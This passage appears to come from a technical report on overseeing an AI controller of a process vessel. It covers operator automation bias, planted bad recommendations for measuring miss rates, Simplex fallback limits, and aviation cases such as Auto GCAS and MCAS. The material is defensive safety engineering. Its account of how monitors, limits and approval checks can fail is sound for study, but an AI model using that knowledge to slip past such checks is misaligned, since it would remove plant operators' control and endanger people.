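Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, however. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one of the 19 diagnoses given during the test was wrong, and the test took no more than an afternoon. The vessel's operator might see 10,000 recommendations over 17 months before getting a bad one. Operators would probably check better than students under the same conditions, but their conditions are worse, and no study here measures the net effect. Unless a plant's operators have been tested, its managers can't rule out a miss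 rate of 5% or of 50%.

### When people do catch errors

Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions, but in both experiments by Manzey and colleagues a majority of students caught the wrong diagnosis (24 of 42 in the first and 77 of 88 in the second). Skitka's unaided students did better still. Reading their own instruments, they missed only about 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce. So people could use the information on the instruments, but having an answer from the aid made them less likely to do so.

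Medicine offers evidence that human and AI judgements can complement each other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two made different kinds of mistake, which tended to cancel out. Adding a person to a group of AI systems improved accuracy, as did adding an AI system to a group of people.

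The apparent conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues may be due to differences in how the judgements were combined. Errors cancel when the person and the AI reach their conclusions independently, but not when the person starts from the AI's answer and looks for a reason to disagree.

A person can also prevent a needless shutdown. If the vessel's level gauge suddenly jumped to 3.9 m, an AI might propose closing the inlet and stopping the process downstream. An operator who saw that inflow and outflow had been equal all morning would suspect the gauge, because the liquid could not have risen nearly two metres that fast. The experiments show little about how often this happens. In the formaldehyde simulation, where plant shutdown was one possible outcome, outcomes were much the same with and without AI support. In any case, the operator's right to refuse should not extend to the safety instrumented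 system.

### Ways to improve the check

Designers can start by making contradictory evidence easy to see. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students looked at 97.6% of the readings they needed when the check was simple, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when it was complicated. On the vessel, the approval screen could show the AI's proposed inflow next to a flow reading from the next stage of the process, which has to come from an instrument that the AI does not use. If the outlet meter reads too high, the reading from the next stage will not match it.

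An operator can look at a reading without taking it in, as Manzey and colleagues observed, so displaying it is not enough. Requiring the operator to type the downstream flow before the approval button works would at least force them to read the number, though this suggestion is untested. Simple reminders seem to help little. In another experiment by Skitka, adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid did not significantly change the number of errors.

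A stronger measure is to have the operator decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of over-reliance in language models that also reviews the research on people, reports that this reduces over-reliance. The vessel's operator would enter an inflow before the screen showed the AI's figure. If the two figures differed widely, both would go back for investigation.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this sequence with people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public. Participants identified an object, received advice from an AI and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are much lower than the 43% in the spacecraft simulation, but the tasks were so different that the order of decisions may not be the reason. The drawback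 in a plant is the time operators would spend. If an operator takes two minutes to decide, 32 decisions a shift would take more than an hour.

Explanations are a popular but unreliable remedy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch.

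On the vessel, "inflow raised because outflow has risen" is a bad explanation because it is persuasive but repeats the false reading that caused the error. "Outlet meter up by 0.5 cubic metres a minute, downstream meter unchanged" is better because it shows the operator a discrepancy to investigate. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) likewise recommends showing reviewers the evidence behind an AI's warning.

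Experiments with control room displays also suggest limits to this approach. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing people what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. They found no such benefit when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

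Plants can also ask for fewer approvals. If automatic limits let small changes through and send only the largest 5% to the operator, the 32 approvals per shift fall to one or two. If all the dangerous recommendations are among the large ones, the operator still sees one every 17 months, but it is now one in 500 of the recommendations they review rather than one in 10,000. The operator can spend ten minutes on each review and still have most of the shift for other work.

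The argument for this is good, but there is little direct evidence for it. Shah's recommendation of manageable workloads for human reviewers is advice, not a measurement. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a shorter run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careful. Those who had seen 5 accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often (13.6%) as those who had seen 20 (11.4%). But that range is too small to show what happens after several thousand correct diagnoses.

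Letting people experience errors has better support. In that experiment, half the students got a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, 2 of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted its answer, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The students who saw the early failure slowly regained their trust in the aid before the second one, but they still checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Because only 2 of them missed the final error, the true miss rate after an early failure could still be as high as about 15%.

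A plant could apply this by mixing deliberately bad recommendations into the normal flow. With two a month for each operator, an operator would see a bad recommendation about every nine shifts instead of every 17 months. The students' sessions lasted two hours at most, so any interval chosen for a plant would be a guess.

Telling people about automation bias helps less. Skitka gave some students specific training on the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among students told only that they must verify the instructions. The training made no difference to errors of omission.

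A second reviewer is the most expensive remedy and, on this evidence, one of the weakest. The same experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two, and Skitka found no significant difference between them. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people checked independently and each missed 54% of errors, only 29% would get past both. A related study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

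The second student also had sums to do, which may have weakened the check, but a second operator in a control room has other work too. People may also make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups as they did alone. A second review is more likely to help if the reviewer uses different instruments and does not know what the first person decided.

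### Measuring the miss rate

An assessor can find out how well an approval step works by planting known-bad recommendations and counting how many the operators approve. These need to be realistic, so a proposal to empty the vessel would be too obvious. Better examples are the AI's own past mistakes, a proposal to raise the inflow moderately when the outflow has not changed, and a proposal to do nothing when the inflow should fall. The last is needed to test whether operators catch errors of omission.

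In the working plant, software has to keep each planted recommendation from reaching the valve, even if the operator approves it. The operator should learn of the test immediately afterwards and return to real readings and a real proposal. If the plant becomes unstable while a planted recommendation is on the screen, the software should withdraw it. Tests that involve a false sensor reading belong in a simulator, because nobody should falsify the instruments of a running plant. In a simulator, however, operators know they are being tested and will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

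The test needs enough planted errors to support its conclusion. Suppose a plant wants to claim that the operator stops at least nine out of ten bad recommendations. By the usual 95% standard, it would need these results:

| Bad recommendations approved | Number planted to show a miss rate below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

With five operators and two planted errors each per month, the smallest test takes about three months. Three misses in 30 would give a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%. As with the alarm drills, pooled results can hide poor performance. An operator who misses a quarter of bad recommendations still has an 18% chance of catching all six planted in that time.

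The result holds only for the conditions of the test. Planted errors make operators more careful, so a site cannot rely on a low miss rate after it stops planting them. The test should include nights and busy periods, and the site should repeat it after a major change to the AI or the approval screen.

Assessors should also count the good recommendations that operators reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that any test of error-catching must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. On the vessel, an operator who rejected 1% of good recommendations would turn down about 70 a year, a hundred times the number of bad recommendations. Some of those rejections would be harmless, but others would delay a necessary cut in the inflow.

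Between tests, the approval log can give early warning that operators are missing errors. A high approval rate means little alone, because even a perfect checker would approve 99.99% of the vessel's recommendations, almost the same as someone who approves everything. Planted errors make the rate more informative. If there are 24 a year, a careful operator should approve no more than about 99.7% of recommendations, and anyone who approves more is missing some. Engineers can also routinely review proposals afterwards. If they judge that 2% needed changing and the operators changed almost none, the operators are probably not checking.

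The time taken for each approval is more revealing. If a trial shows that comparing the level with the two flow readings takes at least 20 seconds, an operator who approves a series of recommendations in three seconds each cannot be making that comparison, unless they were already watching the readings. But the average time can mislead. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. An assessor should therefore compare the time spent on planted errors with the time spent on ordinary recommendations. An operator who takes 25 seconds over each may be looking at the readings without noticing the error.

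*Managing the unexpected* (2025) supports the use of such records. Its statistical analysis of control room behaviour found some measures that predicted whether operators would respond correctly to alarms. A plant would still need to find out which measures predict missed errors on its own approval screen. It should also avoid setting targets for them, since an operator given a 20-second minimum can just wait 20 seconds before clicking. If approval times suddenly fall, the plant would do better to insert more deliberate errors on that shift and count how many are approved.

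## Setting the limits that trigger automatic fallback

An automatic limit works the same way after 7,000 good recommendations as after one, but someone has to set it. If the limit on the vessel's level is too high, the liquid overflows before the fallback takes effect, and if it is too low, the fallback keeps replacing the AI unnecessarily. A design called the Simplex architecture lets engineers work out the latest safe moment to switch without knowing how the AI reaches its decisions.

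### The three parts of a Simplex system

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. The system tries the fast program first, prevents it from adding or deleting items, and checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is always sorted correctly, however bad the fast program is. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as having the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

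*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for control systems. The advanced controller, here the AI, is capable but unproven. The baseline controller, here the vessel's conventional level controller, is simple enough for engineers to verify. The switching logic monitors the plant and selects which controller moves the valve in each control cycle.

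Engineers have to prove only that the baseline controller and the switching logic are safe. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the broader term runtime assurance for such designs. They point out that the proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when that controller changes. A plant could retrain the vessel's AI every month and keep the same limits, although Hobbs and colleagues would still want some evidence that the AI is safe. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple parts, which is a reason to run the fallback logic on separate hardware.

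Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

### The latest safe moment to switch

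The recoverable region is the set of plant conditions from which the baseline controller can still prevent harm. It is smaller than the set of conditions in which no harm has occurred yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. In the faster variant of the vessel, a level of 3.9 m rising by 50 cm a minute is also unrecoverable, because the liquid will reach the rim in 12 seconds and the valve takes a minute to close.

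The logic therefore has to switch early enough that the plant can still recover from the worst state it could reach before the baseline controller takes effect. In the system that Maderbacher and colleagues built, the logic uses a model of the plant to predict every state that each proposed command from the advanced controller could lead to by the end of the control cycle. If all of those states are in the recoverable region, the logic sends the command to the plant. Otherwise, it sends the baseline controller's command. As long as the model is right, the plant never leaves the region, whatever the AI proposes, because it starts there and both the accepted commands and the baseline controller keep it there.

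For the vessel, the rule comes down to simple arithmetic:

highest switching level = overflow level − (worst rate of rise × time for the baseline controller to take effect)

Suppose the logic reads the level every 10 seconds, needs 10 seconds to make the switch, and controls a valve that takes 60 seconds to move. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, show that a monitor has to look ahead by the time needed to stop plus two observation periods, because the plant keeps moving between readings and while the monitor calculates. The total response time is 90 seconds: 20 for the two observation periods, 10 for the switch and 60 for the valve. Doubling it, as engineers do for an operator's response, gives 3 minutes. In that time the worst command raises the level by 15 cm, so the logic must switch at 3.85 m or lower. If everything works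 as expected, the rise stops at 3.925 m.

| | Original vessel | Faster variant |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rise | 5 cm a minute | 50 cm a minute |
| Highest workable alarm for the operator (30 minutes) | 2.5 m | None |
| Highest automatic switch (3 minutes) | 3.85 m | 2.5 m |
| Space between the normal level and the switch | 1.85 m | 0.5 m |

In the faster variant, where no operator could respond in time, the switch stops the rise at 3.25 m.

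In the original vessel, the automatic switch gives the AI more room to operate. Suppose the next stage of the process takes 0.5 cubic metres a minute less than usual for half an hour, and the AI lets the vessel fill to 3.5 m rather than disturb the supply. If the operator is the only safeguard, they have to step in at 2.5 m, after ten minutes, even though the AI is doing something sensible. With an automatic switch at 3.85 m, the AI can stay in control until the flow recovers, because it can use 18.5 cubic metres above the normal level instead of 5.

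A real plant would probably choose a lower limit than 3.85 m. If the gauge can read 5 cm too low, the highest safe setting is 3.80 m. The safety instrumented system must also trip far enough above the fallback limit that it doesn't shut the vessel down while the baseline controller is still taking over. If its response takes 30 seconds and designers allow a minute, it can trip at 3.95 m, only 2.5 cm above the point where the rise should have stopped. Designers can widen this gap by lowering the fallback limit. As long as the limit stays above 3.25 m, an operator who answers the 2.5 m alarm in time will stop the rise before the fallback triggers.

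The logic must also check the level much more often than an AI may issue commands. If the vessel's logic read the level only every five minutes, the interval in Google's cooling system, its response would take just over 11 minutes. Doubling that time would put the switch at about 2.9 m. The faster variant could overflow between two readings.

All of these figures depend on the worst rate of rise, which is 5 cm a minute only because a limit on the AI's commands caps the extra inflow at 0.5 cubic metres a minute. If the AI could add 2 cubic metres a minute, the switch would have to move down to 3.4 m. A physical fault can also make the 5 cm figure wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that such faults can change how a plant behaves, so that the original Simplex design may no longer work. If the vessel's normal outflow is 2 cubic metres a minute and the outlet blocks during the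 worst command, the level rises by 25 cm a minute. The space above 3.85 m then fills in 36 seconds, well before the valve has closed.

### Signals that can trigger the switch

The level is the obvious quantity to monitor because the accident to prevent is an overflow. Other signals can give earlier warning or catch faults that the level gauge misses.

| Signal | Possible trigger on the vessel | What it misses |
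|---|---|---|
| Size and rate of commands | Extra inflow above 0.5 cubic metres a minute, or too sudden a change | A permitted inflow that is wrong for the conditions |
| Plant state | Level above 3.85 m | A stuck gauge, or harm that does not affect the level |
| Loss of signal | No command or reading for 30 seconds | A system that keeps sending wrong values |
| Disagreement with a physical model | Measured and calculated levels drift 20 cm apart within ten minutes | Slow faults, or anything the model leaves out |
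| Unfamiliar inputs | Readings unlike any in the training data | False readings that look normal |
| The AI's own confidence | Confidence below a set value | Confident mistakes |

A physical model can be very simple. The volume in the vessel should change by the inflow minus the outflow, so conventional software can calculate the expected level. If the gauge sticks at 1.8 m while the AI adds an extra 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the level limit never triggers, but after four minutes the calculated level is 20 cm above the reading. The model also detects an outlet meter that reads too high, because the calculated level stays steady while the gauge shows a rise. The two are again 20 cm apart after four minutes, so the logic can switch to the fallback at 2.2 m, 33 minutes before the level limit would have triggered.

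Slow faults are harder to find this way. If the two flow meters have a combined error of 0.05 cubic metres a minute, the calculated level drifts by 30 cm in an hour. The software therefore has to restart the calculation from the measured level every ten minutes or so, and it can't distinguish a small leak from meter error.

Loss of signal is the easiest fault to detect. Hobbs and colleagues describe software that checks for a missing "heartbeat", a regular message showing that a component is running, and checks whether incoming values are reasonable. The heartbeat check catches a crashed program, but a program that is running normally and giving bad commands still sends its heartbeat.

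Signals about the AI itself are a weaker basis for a limit. A check for unfamiliar inputs is useful during an unusual start-up, but it would miss a gauge stuck at 1.8 m because 1.8 m is an ordinary level. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimates of a model's uncertainty can flag unreliable output but cannot guarantee safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models, such as language models. Each component would report an unknown or degraded status when its inputs or uncertainty went out of bounds. A plant could reasonably switch to the baseline controller on such a report, but high confidence should never override the level limit.

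Every extra trigger also adds false trips. If six triggers each act needlessly once every two years, the plant has three false trips a year. Averaging the readings reduces false trips but delays the response. During a steady rise, an average over the last minute lags 30 seconds behind the true level, which puts it 2.5 cm too low in the original vessel and 25 cm too low in the faster one.

### Correcting a command instead of switching

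The logic does not have to take control away from the AI. It can change each unsafe command by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe, a method that Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering. On the vessel, a filter could forbid any rise fast enough to reach the rim within 3 minutes:

permitted rate of rise = (4.0 m − level) ÷ 3 minutes

At 3.85 m the level may rise by at most 5 cm a minute, so the filter just allows the AI's worst command. At 3.91 m the limit is 3 cm a minute, and the filter cuts the extra inflow from 0.5 to 0.3 cubic metres a minute. The level rises ever more slowly towards the rim without reaching it, provided the valve responds at once. If the valve took a minute to move, the filter would need a wider margin.

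A filter interferes less than a switch, but it leaves a faulty AI in control of a nearly full vessel. It also requires more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that in complicated systems the calculation may finish late or find no command that satisfies every constraint. Filtering seems better suited to a basically sound AI whose commands sometimes go slightly too far, but switching is safer if the AI may have failed.

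Switching can cause chattering, in which control passes rapidly between the AI and the fallback. If the vessel's logic returns control to the AI as soon as the level drops to 3.84 m, the worst command can raise the level to the limit again in 12 seconds. Repeated switching wears out the valve and keeps the vessel almost full. Maderbacher and colleagues saw rapid switching in a simulation of two connected water tanks, where the advanced controller constantly commanded a high inflow and the tanks ended up nearly full.

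A separate, lower threshold for returning control prevents this. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. If the AI gets control back only below 3.0 m, even the worst command takes 17 minutes to reach 3.85 m again. Hobbs and colleagues also describe latched systems, which keep the baseline controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator deciding to return control after assessing the problem.

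Researchers disagree about whether filters chatter too. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters avoid the problem because their corrections vary smoothly. Jäger and colleagues say that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. The two accounts may differ because real sensor readings are not as smooth as the mathematics.

### Switching later without giving up the guarantee

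Engineers usually calculate a recoverable region smaller than the real one because they have to allow for every uncertainty, so the logic switches more often than necessary. For the vessel in the faster variant, the 2.5 m limit is based on the worst command. The logic could easily recover some of the lost room by using the command the AI actually proposed. A command that adds 1 cubic metre a minute raises the level by only 30 cm in 3 minutes, so the logic could allow it up to 3.7 m while still blocking the worst command above 2.5 m.

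Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region while the system is running. When the advanced controller proposes a command that leads outside the known region, their software checks whether the baseline controller could recover from there, and extends the region if it could. If not, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the system back and adds it to the baseline controller. In a simple example where a value had to stay between −3 and 8, the region initially covered −1 to 2 and grew to cover −1 to 8.

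Maderbacher and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated racing car. Deciding whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds, and proving that a new state was safe took less than a second. Repairing the baseline controller was much slower. Simulations of ten laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 hours on another, so they recommend making repairs in a simulator before the system goes into use.

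Jäger and colleagues gave a delivery robot two baseline controllers with different strengths. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while the researchers reversed its steering commands. They simulated each arrangement 1,000 times. With both controllers available, the logic switched when the robot was an average of 0.439 m off its path, compared with 0.406 m or 0.392 m with only one, depending on which. The robot stayed within 1 m in every run.

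That gain is modest, and tests on the real robot show that a modelling error can easily outweigh it. In simulation, looking ahead by one control step of 0.05 seconds was enough. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed more than 11 m from its path in the worst case. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps kept it within 1 m in every arrangement tested. The simple model had left out effects such as wheel slip. A plant that calculates a 1.5-minute response for its vessel should likewise time the real valve before relying on a limit of 3.85 m.

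Bansal and colleagues got a larger improvement by letting the safety layer use part of the AI's output, which safety standards normally prohibit. They simulated a car whose AI had failed to detect an obstacle in the next lane. With an earlier design, the safety layer often stopped the car, which completed its route in 1 run out of 10. When the safety layer could use the AI's lane detection to tell that the obstacle was in another lane, the car completed 7 runs out of 10. The car had no collisions with either design.

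The safety guarantee holds only if the borrowed output is independent of the function that the safety layer protects, the lane detection is correct, and the sensors are working. On the vessel, the fallback logic could not use a level reading that the AI had processed for its own use, because an error in that reading would affect both the AI and the fallback.

Bansal and colleagues also tried telling the AI which constraint its plan had violated and letting it plan again before the safety layer took over. With this change, 29 of 39 runs in a separate driving simulation reached their destination. The vessel's logic could do the same by rejecting an excessive inflow and giving the AI one chance to propose a smaller one, as long as this did not use up the 3 minutes.

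### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft offer some of the best evidence that automatic limits can work, although their main controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 in effect takes over at the last point from which the aircraft can recover. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up, and if that path would come too close to the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up by itself.

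Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic recovery system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor radioed three times, but the student was still unconscious. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

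Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots in *Auto GCAS*. An earlier count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground. These figures do not show how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily.

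The designers of Auto GCAS worried a great deal about false activations. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of earlier systems, because pilots learned to ignore the warnings. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS was required to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

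To decide how late an automatic pull-up should begin, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA system for small aircraft on the same two qualities, protection and nuisance.

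The original vessel meets a similar standard, since the switch at 3.85 m acts only if the operator has not answered the alarm in time. In the faster variant, the switch has to act before any operator could, so staff are more likely to find it intrusive. But some false trips may be acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighter aircraft with lift doors, where reopening needlessly does little harm. An unnecessary switch is more like a lift door reopening if the baseline controller can run the vessel reasonably well.

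### The Boeing 737 MAX and the danger of a single sensor

Automatic protection can also cause an accident. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which was conventional software rather than AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if their readings disagree.

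Auto GCAS has a similar precaution. According to the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to the system, it disables itself if it cannot verify its orientation readings, so that it does not steer the aircraft into the ground by mistake.

The vessel has the same weakness as MCAS if its fallback depends on one gauge. Suppose the gauge sticks at 1.8 m and the logic switches to the baseline controller because it has lost the AI's signal. The controller receives a low reading, opens the inlet and keeps it open until the vessel overflows. A second gauge would let the logic detect that the readings disagree, and a third would let it use the two that agree.

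If the readings conflict and the logic can't determine which is right, the best response depends on the equipment. Doing nothing makes sense in a fighter aircraft, where a mistaken manoeuvre could kill the pilot. On the vessel, the logic can close the inlet, because a vessel with no inflow cannot overflow whatever its level.

### Harmful commands within the limits

The main objection to automatic limits is that a command can satisfy all of them and still be wrong. For example, the vessel's worst command is within the permitted range.

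Sha's answer is that a command is safe to carry out if the plant will still be recoverable afterwards. The logic therefore doesn't need to judge whether the command is correct, which may be impossible. At 2.0 m the worst command does no immediate harm, so the logic allows it. If the AI keeps issuing it, the level rises and the logic blocks the command at 3.85 m. The mistake disturbs production but does not cause a spill.

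Automatic fallback works only if the logic monitors something that reveals the harm early enough for the baseline controller to prevent it. The level reading, for instance, would not reveal that the wrong liquid had been delivered. The resulting reaction might trip a temperature limit, but closing the inlet may not stop the reaction once it has started. The operator or an instrument that identifies the liquid has to catch this error before the liquid enters the vessel.

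Commands that are acceptable individually can also cause harm in combination. An AI that adjusts the valve every few seconds may wear it out without breaking any limit on flow or level. Several vessels that each drain at a permitted rate can together overload a shared pipe. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that designers can rarely capture every constraint in one mathematical description, and that a safeguard must account for the systems connected to it. Engineers could limit valve movements per hour and the combined flow, but only if they had foreseen these problems.

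The objection is therefore partly right, especially for limits that copy the AI's normal operating range. Engineers can do better by starting from the plant's list of hazards and asking, for each one, which measurement would reveal it and whether the baseline controller would still have time to act. An overflow passes this test on both versions of the vessel, but the wrong liquid does not, and lowering the level limit would not help.

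## Choosing what to fall back to and managing the switch

Once a limit triggers and the logic disconnects the AI, something else has to set the vessel's inflow. There are five options, and the best one depends on why the switch happened. Suppose 2 cubic metres of liquid a minute normally flow through the vessel.

| Fallback | What happens on the vessel | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The inflow stays where the AI left it | During a short loss of signal, if the last command was sound |
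| Baseline controller | A simple level controller adjusts the inflow | When the gauge works and the level is still recoverable |
| Reduced output | The vessel and the stages around it run at half flow | When the process is stable at low flow |
| Shutdown | The inlet closes, then the outlet | When the plant can stay stopped without harm |
| Handover to a person | The operator sets the inflow by hand | When conditions change slowly and the operator is in practice |

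Holding the last command suits a brief communication fault. If the outflow drops by 0.5 cubic metres a minute during a five-minute hold, the level rises by 25 cm, which is harmless if it started at 2.0 m. After a high-level trip, holding is the worst choice, because a vessel at 3.85 m with the worst command still in force would overflow in three minutes.

Reduced output gives everyone more time. A blocked outlet raises the level by 20 cm a minute at full flow but only 10 cm a minute at half flow. The stages on either side have to slow down as well, because halving the inflow alone would drain the vessel from 2.0 m to empty in 20 minutes.

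Even a shutdown needs planning. If the inlet closes when the level is 3.85 m and the outlet stays open, the vessel empties in about 19 minutes, and a pump drawing from it would then run dry. Similarly, a robot that stops halfway through a lift is still holding the load. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns that stopping an industrial robot mid-action can create risks of its own, and advises automation teams to define approved exit states in advance.

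The baseline controller is the natural first fallback for the vessel after a lost signal or a high level. If the gauges disagree, or the level keeps rising after the switch, the logic should close the inlet.

### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A petrol storage tank is one example. If its inlet valve closes, the petrol stays in the tank and the delivery is delayed.

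A data centre's cooling has to keep running because the servers continue to produce heat. The fallback must therefore be another way of running the cooling, such as the conventional controls that the AI replaced. A nuclear plant's protection system can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off heat, so a safe state also has to include working cooling.

Some equipment is still dangerous after it has been shut down. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes a distillation column in Mississippi that exploded in 2002, five weeks after the plant had shut it down. Staff had left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. They thought they had isolated the column, but steam leaked through manual valves and heated the chemical until it decomposed. The explosion injured three workers. The CSB recommends monitoring temperature and pressure in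 equipment on standby, and having procedures for when to empty it.

Bainbridge thinks failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

### Switching without a jolt

Switching to the baseline controller can itself disturb the plant if that controller's first command differs sharply from the AI's last one. Engineers prevent this with a method called bumpless transfer.

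An ordinary level controller combines two corrections. Suppose the first adds 1 cubic metre a minute to the vessel's inflow for each metre the level is below 2.0 m. The second grows by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, every minute, for each metre of shortfall. This second correction lets the controller return the level to exactly 2.0 m after the outflow changes.

Now suppose the AI keeps the level at 1.8 m for a good reason, while the baseline controller runs in the background without control of the valve. The controller's output grows because its corrections have no effect on the level. After two hours, that output would open the valve fully, letting in 4 cubic metres a minute. If the AI's signal then fails, which is harmless in itself, the baseline controller takes over, the inflow doubles and the level rises by 20 cm a minute. The accumulated correction starts to shrink only when the level passes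 2.0 m, so the vessel fills to about 3 m and sets off a high-level alarm before the controller can bring the level back down.

To avoid this, the baseline controller tracks the AI's output:

1. While the AI is in control, the baseline controller reads the command that actually reaches the valve, here 2.0 cubic metres a minute.
2. In every cycle, it resets its accumulated correction so that its own output would match that command. At 1.8 m the first correction is 0.2, so it sets the remainder to 1.8.
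3. When the logic switches, it stops the tracking and connects the baseline controller to the valve. The controller's first command is 2.0, so the valve does not move.
4. The controller then works normally. It raises the inflow by about 0.02 cubic metres a minute in the first minute and brings the level back to 2.0 m gradually.

Switching back to the AI needs the same care. The AI should start from the inflow the baseline controller has set, with a limit on how quickly it can change that inflow.

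A smooth transfer is a mistake when the AI's last command caused the switch. If the worst command raises the level to 3.85 m and triggers the switch, tracking makes the baseline controller start at an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres a minute. With the settings above, the controller would take more than two minutes to remove the extra inflow, and the level would keep rising during that time. After a high-level trip, the controller should therefore start from the normal inflow or less, even though the valve will jump.

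### The risks of stopping and restarting

A plant that shuts down has to start up again, and start-ups are dangerous. According to the CSB, the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety found that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. That figure dates from a 1992 review of large property losses.

Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, by two ExxonMobil engineers, reports that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in start-ups, shutdowns and other unusual operations, but has more than half of its safety incidents then. On average, an hour of unusual operation therefore has at least nine times as many incidents as a normal hour. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* traces the figure to 500 incidents collected in 1996. The engineers' definition of unusual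 operation also includes runaway reactions and leaks, which are accidents already under way. If the original study used the same definition, the ratio is too high.

Insurance data also link large losses to changes in operation. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 analysis of large losses at oil, gas and petrochemical sites. Failures in operations were the main cause of 57% of the losses, and 63% of those happened during a change such as a start-up, a shutdown or a switch between pieces of equipment. These changes therefore accounted for about 36% of all the losses, and start-up was by far the most common trigger. CSB (2005) reports that three of the 38 major incidents it had investigated since 1998 occurred during start-ups of continuous processes, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170.

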